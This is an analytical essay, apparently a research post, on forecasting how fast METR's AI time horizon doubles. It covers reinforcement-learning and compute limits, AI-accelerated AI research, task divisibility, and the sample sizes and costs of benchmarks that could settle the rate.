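| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 4.9 months | October 2027 | March 2029 | February 2030 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | March 2030 | July 2031 |

The longest tasks in TH2 take about 200 hours, so METR would need new tasks to check anything beyond the first column.

The interval is somewhat useful for forecasting one year ahead but almost useless for two, because it widens quickly. Its two ends give horizons of about 220 and 2,100 hours for November 2027. A year later, they give 1,200 hours and 110,000 hours, which is 55 working years.

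An error in the current horizon shifts a long forecast less than an error in the rate. If Astra's true horizon were four hours instead of 40, reaching a working year would take another 3.3 doublings, which adds 12 months at 3.6 months each. If the true doubling time were seven months instead of 3.6, the date would be 19 months later. The 12-month delay is the same for every target, but the delay from a slower rate grows with the length of the target. The two delays are equal at a target of about 460 hours, or eleven and a half weeks of work.

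Most known errors in the level are much smaller than tenfold. ErnestScribbler found that the usual differences between people's speeds shift it by 2.3 times, which moves the date by about four months. Differences between kinds of work are larger. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when its software horizon was about two hours. Coffee-making is therefore almost six doublings, or 21 months, behind software even if it improves as fast, and nobody has shown that it does.

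### How long can reinforcement learning keep growing?

One argument for slower growth is that the speed-up probably came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which can't continue at the same pace forever. Around 2024, developers began to put much more computing power into this kind of training, and the gains that Epoch AI found were mostly in programming and mathematics, where it works best. A developer that puts only a small share of its computing power into reinforcement learning can increase that amount very fast by moving computing power from other training, but there is a limited amount to move.

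Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning uses 5% of a developer's training compute, and that this amount grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share would rise 2.5 times a year, to about 12% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three, and would reach the whole budget soon after. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total. The date depends heavily on the starting share. Reaching the whole budget would take five years from 1%, and less than two from 20%.

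This training also takes more computing power as tasks get longer. An agent practising on a 40-hour task may have to do a great deal of work before a program can check whether it passed, so it gets fewer results to learn from than it would with the same computing power on one-hour tasks.

Agents must become more reliable for their time horizon to keep doubling. In a simple model, an agent has a fixed chance, for each hour of human work in the task, of making a mistake that it can't recover from. This chance must halve each time the horizon doubles. It is about 1.7% an hour for a 40-hour horizon and 0.035% for a 2,000-hour horizon. The model is too simple, because it puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR usually finds a fifth. But it shows that developers have to keep halving the failure rate every few months to keep the doubling time constant.

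I think the argument is right that the boost from moving computing power into reinforcement learning must fade, but it is much weaker evidence of when growth in the horizon will slow. Developers could get more out of the same amount of training, and the link between spending on reinforcement learning and the horizon has been loose so far. Greenblatt observed that big increases in spending had brought no very large jump by August 2025, so the end of those increases may not cause a sudden stop either.

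### Slower growth in computing power

Once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, the growth of total compute matters more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon's growth rate as proportional to the growth rate of compute.

The horizon in their model depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, which determines how much a developer gets from each unit of compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing power too. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a short adjustment, this gives

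growth of algorithms = (λ/β) · growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so its doubling time doubles.

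Whitfill and his co-authors tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for horizon against compute fitted the 30 data points well (R² = 0.906), and fitted better after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute (R² = 0.949). The paper does not treat the test as decisive. The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

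Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI agents will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the growth required to reach them comes after the slowdown.

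These dates assume the old seven-month trend, so they are already outdated. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches one month around July 2027, before the slowdown begins. If it then started to double every seven months at the beginning of 2028, it would reach a working year in February 2029. That is only about seven months later than with no slowdown, because two thirds of the doublings needed would already have happened. The same calculation applies if reinforcement learning can't be scaled up any further from the beginning of 2028. A slowdown that started today would delay a working-year horizon by 19 months.

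The model also does not easily explain recent growth. The horizon has grown almost twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, so if γ is constant, compute should also have grown almost twice as fast. In its study of Anthropic, which covers a later speed-up, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Developers seem to have found ways to get more from each increase in compute, which the model does not account for. Slower compute growth could still slow the horizon's growth, but from a faster starting rate.

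It's also unclear that compute growth will slow on schedule, because more revenue pays for more chips. The 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. That shift can't keep speeding up growth for long, because once Anthropic makes up most of the total, revenue can only keep growing that fast if Anthropic does.

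### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute, not researchers' time, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption excludes the possibility that AI models do so much of the research that progress speeds up without more compute. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that something like this speedup has started.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

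Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

If the horizon's growth sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 1.9 months, and the horizon would reach a working year in October 2027. But this projection probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because METR's 3.6-month estimate already includes models released since October 2025.

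Part of the 1.9 may also come from a jump that won't happen again. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the growth rate, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matched the points quite well. In a projection, a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, so only the faster growth has an increasing effect.

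METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR nevertheless reported seeing no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

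A twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, and algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the growth, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithmic progress, which means four to nine times as much labour.

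Even that isn't enough to sustain the faster rate, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain it. Cotra therefore thinks the labour speed-up today may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

A fixed amount of help from AI would speed up the trend only temporarily. If AI made every researcher ten times as fast and then never improved, progress would speed up at first, then gradually slow again as each new idea took more work to find. For the horizon to keep doubling at a faster rate, each generation of models must help with research noticeably more than the last.

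In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this feedback into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. On the second stage, a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. Compute could still become the limit later, particularly if some of the best algorithms only show their value in very large training runs. Davidson concludes that progress might or might not keep accelerating once AI has fully automated AI research.

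Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a quantitative model to study the similar question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of researchers. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same compute is spread over more tasks if only capability does.

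For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of times each doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above one. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he randomly sampled each input from its uncertainty distribution, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of cases.

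Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which he assumes doubles every four to seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would raise that estimate but barely change his overall answer, because efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of his draws. A fast-growing horizon is therefore poor evidence that growth will accelerate. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of his draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the limit, so its 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

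The AI Futures Project responded more strongly to METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers.

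Their methods still give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Two data points on how much AI speeds up research therefore have a large effect on the forecast.

AI is probably already adding to the growth of the horizon, which is the best reason to expect a doubling time below 3.6 months. But METR's assessment covers one company and mostly well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks it uses are increasingly saturated. The assessment supports giving some weight to the fast end of METR's interval, though I don't think it justifies forecasting a doubling time of 1.8 months.

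### Do year-long tasks exist?

A projection to 2,000 hours assumes there are tasks of that length to measure. Cotra questioned this in March 2026, because longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting each other. A month-long software project splits fairly well, and may go better if someone first writes a design document and breaks the work into tickets. Companies nearly always divide projects that take several person-years.

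If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an agent may not need a 2,000-hour horizon to finish 2,000 hours of work. Cotra suggests that agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep careful records. Agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate.

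Astra's reported 50% horizon is one doubling short of 80 hours, but "consistently" requires a success rate above 50%. If the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds, Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, which is 3.3 doublings short of 80 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach 80 hours in November 2027, eight months before the 50% horizon reaches a working year.

Cotra doubts that splitting projects into tickets will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that tickets don't capture. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need that understanding might itself be a two-month task. This is a good objection, but splitting would still help. A two-month task is a third as long as a six-month one, so agents would be able to complete it 1.6 doublings sooner, which is almost six months on these numbers.

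Mistakes in the pieces are a bigger problem. Suppose a 1,000-hour project divides into 25 pieces of 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each. The chance that it finishes all 25 on the first attempt is about three in 100 million. If the agent can tell which pieces failed, it can retry them, and it would need about 50 attempts in total if the attempts were independent. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. If agents fail a third of all possible pieces every time, as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the chance that a 25-piece project contains no such pieces is about one in 25,000. Splitting therefore works best when tests catch mistakes early and a manager can substitute a different piece for one the agents can't do.

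METR leaves out tasks that split trivially, but most large projects are only partly divisible, and the time horizon doesn't work well for them. If METR excluded every project that a good manager could divide, it would have very few year-long tasks left, perhaps little more than a mathematician's year of work on a single hard conjecture. If it included them all, the time horizon could rise sharply once agents learned to manage each other, even if they got little better at the work on each piece. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is a similar effect among short tasks.

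One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by "team time", the calendar time a large team would need. A thousand separate one-hour problems would then count as about an hour, while a project that is hard to divide would still count as long. Changing the unit would also change the doubling time. Suppose a large team needs 30 hours for a task that takes one person 40, and 500 hours for a project that takes one person 2,000. Going from the task to the project is 5.6 doublings in one person's time but 4.1 in team time. If agents take 20 months to make that progress, the doubling time is about 3.5 months in one person's time and about five months in team time.

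## What data would settle the rate?

About 18 months of results on one fixed task suite could distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven, if people had timed enough of the suite's long tasks. One year of results would give only about an even chance of telling them apart. Testing more models doesn't help if the task lengths are wrong.

### How many models, over how long

A horizon that doubles every four months grows by 0.107 more doublings a month than one that doubles every seven months (1/4 versus 1/7). If both start at the same length, the faster horizon is 2.4 times as long as the slower one after a year and 5.9 times as long after two.

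Whether a fitted trend can show this difference depends on the standard error of its slope:

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is how far models typically fall from the trend, in doublings; t is each model's release date, in months; and t̄ is the average release date. Models released far from the average date add most to the sum, so extending the period helps more than adding models within it.

The last column assumes that models scatter around the trend by half a doubling and that ten new frontier models come out each year. Ten is slightly generous, since six models set records on TH1 in nine months of 2025. The column shows how often the 95% interval would exclude a doubling time of seven months if the true one were four.

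| Period | Models | Standard error (doublings a month) | Gap in standard errors | Chance of excluding seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 0.132 | 0.8 | About 10% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.046 | 2.3 | About 53% |
| 18 months | 15 | 0.025 | 4.3 | About 98% |
| 24 months | 20 | 0.016 | 6.6 | Over 99% |

A gap of 2.3 standard errors may not be enough, because half of all estimates fall below the true rate and we have to estimate the scatter from the same ten models.

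Smaller differences in the rate take longer to detect. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months and its January one of 4.3 differ by only 0.045 doublings a month, so it would take about two years to tell them apart. A change in the rate is also harder to show than the rate itself, because both the old and the new rate are uncertain. With ten models in each of two successive years, a fall in the doubling time from 3.6 to 1.9 months would be a change of 3.8 standard errors, but a 50% increase in the rate would be only 2.1.

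### Errors that all the models share

The formula assumes that each model's error is independent of the others, but a fault in a task affects the results of every model that attempts it. Suppose the true horizon grows from 10 hours to 40 in a year, which is a doubling every six months. If researchers time the 10-hour tasks correctly but think the 40-hour tasks take 80 hours, the measured horizon grows from 10 hours to 80, a doubling every four months. Testing more models would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

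We can add this to the calculation. Let τ be the uncertainty, in doublings, about how much more the suite exaggerates at the end of a period of T months than at the start. Then

(total standard error)² = σ² / Σ(t − t̄)² + (τ/T)²

If τ is one doubling, the rate estimated from ten models over a year has a total standard error of 0.095 doublings per month. The difference between four-month and seven-month doubling times is then 1.1 standard errors, down from 2.3 when τ is zero. If τ is half a doubling and there are 15 models over 18 months, the difference is 2.9 standard errors. Better tasks and timings reduce τ, but adding models doesn't.

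METR's published intervals cover only part of this error, because they allow for a different choice of tasks but not for wrong human times.

Because of these errors, a single measurement in July 2027 might not settle the rate. A horizon of 43 hours in November 2026, slightly above the 40 reported for GPT-6 Astra, would reach 200 hours by July 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 95 hours if it doubled every seven. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a measurement of 140 hours would be compatible with both rates.

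The gap between the two forecasts grows with time. By February 2028 they would be about 190 and 750 hours, but the longest tasks in TH2 take about 200 hours, so METR couldn't measure the higher figure.

### A suite that could decide it

One way around this is to run old and new models on the same long tasks and compare their success rates. With METR's usual slope of β = 0.6, an agent with a 43-hour horizon should succeed on about 21% of 200-hour tasks. By January 2028, the best agents should succeed on 47% if horizons double every seven months and on 73% if they double every 3.6 months. Testing either forecast requires no tasks longer than 200 hours. The change in log odds is β times the number of doublings, so it doesn't depend on the tasks' exact length.

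This comparison still needs a good estimate of β. If β were 1.0, a seven-month doubling time would raise success from 21% to 66%, which is much closer to the fast forecast. Estimating β requires tasks of several lengths, say from 40 to 200 hours, and accurate ratios between the times humans take to complete them.

The suite also needs enough tasks. When β is 0.6, success near 50% falls by about 15 percentage points for each doubling of task length. If an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a task, 40 unrelated tasks are enough to estimate its success rate to within about 15 points. That gives its horizon to within a factor of two either way, which is roughly METR's usual interval. Estimating the horizon to within a factor of 1.4 would take 160 tasks.

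Researchers should set the rule for choosing tasks, and choose the tasks, before any of the models attempt them. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks in TH1.1, and it says rebuilding the suite showed the importance of defining which tasks a suite represents. One possible rule is to draw tasks at random from finished projects at several organisations. If a task later turns out to be broken, researchers should apply the correction to every model, including the old ones.

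Old models are hard to test because developers withdraw them. METR could run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks only because they were still available at the time. Developers could keep retired models available to outside testers at little cost. The testing itself is manageable. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly to set up the model, restart failed runs and check for cheating.

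The human times are comparable only if the people who attempt 200-hour tasks are as skilled as those who attempt 40-hour ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether they are with METR's public data. Giving every baseliner the same few one-hour tasks first would be an inexpensive check. If the people assigned to the longest tasks take 30% longer on these, researchers can correct for the difference. Assigning people to long tasks at random would be better, though some would refuse.

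The tasks should also all be private, unlike those in TH1.1. For open models that other companies host, METR already uses only providers that keep no data from its private tasks. Keeping tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, so the suite should include some topics that the testing group keeps secret until the end. If models improve much faster on the announced topics than on the secret ones, training on similar tasks probably explains part of the rate.

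Budgets matter because giving one model five times as many tokens more than tripled its horizon in the Lyptus cybersecurity study. Evaluators could run each model twice, once with a fixed dollar budget and once with a budget large enough that increasing it further no longer raises the model's score. This would produce two different trends, both useful.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks. The first shows each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, and would reveal any range between 40 and 200 hours where difficulty stops rising. The second shows models' predicted success at a range of task lengths.

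### What the timings would cost

For TH2, METR offered baseliners $200 to $350 an hour, several times the $50 to $100 that Witkin reports for its earlier tasks. At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000.

Forty tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 40 to 200 hours would take about 100 hours each on average. If METR wanted three successful attempts at each task, and half of all attempts failed but took just as long as the successful ones, it would need 24,000 hours of work. That is 12 working years, nearly ten times the total for the 2025 paper, and would cost $4.8 million to $8.4 million.

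METR could get most of the benefit for less. Barry's modelling note for METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, compared with a factor of four for researchers' guesses. Averaging over 40 tasks reduces the random error to about 0.18 doublings for single attempts and 0.24 for guesses, both of which are small. The better reason to time people is that the guesses may all be too high or all too low, and averaging would not remove that error.

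So it might be enough to time people on a random sample of tasks and use the results to correct the other guesses. On Barry's figures, one successful attempt at each of about 28 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting guesses that are twice as long as they should be. At the same failure rate, that would take 5,600 hours and cost $1.1 million to $2 million. The sample has to be random because if METR used only the tasks that people finished, it would leave out the hardest ones. When nobody finishes a task, researchers can still treat the time spent on failed attempts as a minimum.

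Finding baseliners may be harder than finding the money to pay them. A 200-hour attempt takes five weeks of full-time work, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in those 20 weeks. If the aim is to measure unaided human time, baseliners would also have to work without AI, which good programmers are increasingly reluctant to do.

METR ran into this reluctance in its randomised trials of how much AI speeds up developers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says some developers refused to take part, or left out some tasks, because they expected AI to speed that work up. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested. If developers hold back more work as AI improves, this bias will grow, and such trials will understate how fast the speed-up is increasing. Many developers also ran several agents at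 once, so the time taken on each task no longer measured the labour it required.

### Substitutes for human times

Researchers can compare two AI models, rather than AI with no AI, so that no participant has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

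This is much quicker than timing a 200-hour task, because each participant works for only eight hours however capable the models are. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether the gains were getting larger. But a 1.8-fold speed-up can't be converted into a number of doublings of the time horizon, and one task is a very small sample. The task may also understate how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6 at other work, because Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation.

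Language models could instead estimate how long the tasks take people, as they did for WeirdML. The four models used there sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten, so researchers would have to check the estimates against measured times. Estimates that are accurate for two-hour tasks could be badly wrong for 200-hour ones, so researchers would still need to time people on some long tasks, though the estimates could reduce the number.

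Price is a poor substitute for hours until someone explains a result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Clients pay more for jobs that take longer, yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that he still didn't know why.

Another option is to track an ability score, like the ECI or Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, instead of how long tasks take humans. Researchers could then detect faster progress even on tasks nobody has timed, but they couldn't tell whether task length had doubled, because the scores aren't measured in hours.

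### Company records

Records from real work could test the trend without artificial tasks. With β at 0.6, a doubling time of seven months predicted a 35% success rate at OpenAI in October, and a doubling time of 3.6 months predicted 49%. About 200 tasks in each month would usually be enough to tell those rates apart. Keeping the tasks comparable would be harder than collecting enough of them.

A company could sort its tasks by kind and length, then calculate each month's success rate using the mix from the first month, so that changes in the mix wouldn't affect the rate. But staff may still choose harder tasks within each category, so it would be better to save several hundred real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and give the same requests to every new model. The company would have to keep the finished work out of the models' training data, or new models could have learned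 the answers.

Studies should also record how much help people give the agent. An agent that completes a two-hour task with 20 minutes of help is useful, but it shouldn't count as completing the task alone. Kwa's note lists the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and writing code themselves, and suggests that measuring this would take editor logs or screen recordings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, and that outside organisations build time-tracking software for the purpose.

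Companies won't want to publish everything. For sensitive figures, such as how a company divides its computing power, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. Totals would be a poor way to measure a doubling time, because they can rise when a company with better agents does a larger share of the work, even if no company's agents improve.

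An outside auditor could check each company's records separately. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a partial model for this. METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, but readers still couldn't check the calculation. Estimating a doubling time requires much less disclosure than that assessment did. For each range of task lengths, the company would need to publish the number of tasks, successes and minutes of human help. These figures would probably reveal little to a competitor.

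### Results that would decide each claim

Cotra's forecast was useful because she published her percentiles before the results came in. People who disagree about the rate could likewise publish a test before the results come in. All intervals in this table are 95% intervals that include uncertainty about the tasks and how long they take humans. Any result that meets neither condition leaves the claim open.

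| Claim | Test | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling was always faster than every seven months | Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on new, timed short tasks | Whole interval below seven months | Interval includes seven months and excludes four |
| Doubling sped up around 2024 | Models from 2019 to 2026 on one suite, with the break set in advance at o1-preview | Later rate faster, and the interval for the ratio of rates excludes 1 | Interval for the ratio includes 1 and excludes 1.5 |
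| Doubling is now faster than every seven months | About 15 new models over 18 months, on a suite fixed beforehand | Whole interval below seven months | Interval includes seven months and excludes four |
| Bad guesses about long tasks produced the fast rate | The TH2 trend recalculated with measured times | Interval moves to include seven months and exclude four | Whole interval stays below seven months |
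| The rate is still rising | Ability scores over two successive years | Second year faster, and the interval for the ratio excludes 1 | Interval for the ratio includes 1 and excludes 1.5 |
| Horizons on real work double faster than every seven months | The same saved company tasks, given to each new model | Whole interval below seven months | Interval includes seven months and excludes four |
| Run length doubles faster than every seven months | Successive models on the same tasks, with the same instructions and no time limit | Whole interval for the median run's doubling time below seven months | Median run stays the same or gets shorter |

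The gap between the thresholds is deliberate, to allow for an inconclusive result. If the true doubling time is five and a half months, an 18-month test will probably rule out neither four months nor seven, and people should be able to report that without either side claiming to have been proved right.

Researchers could start testing past models and TH2's human times now, since neither test depends on future releases. Testing the current rate would take until about mid-2028. Testing whether the rate is still rising has to rely on ability scores, because two more years of doubling every 3.6 months would take the horizon past 4,000 hours, and no one could time people on enough tasks that long.
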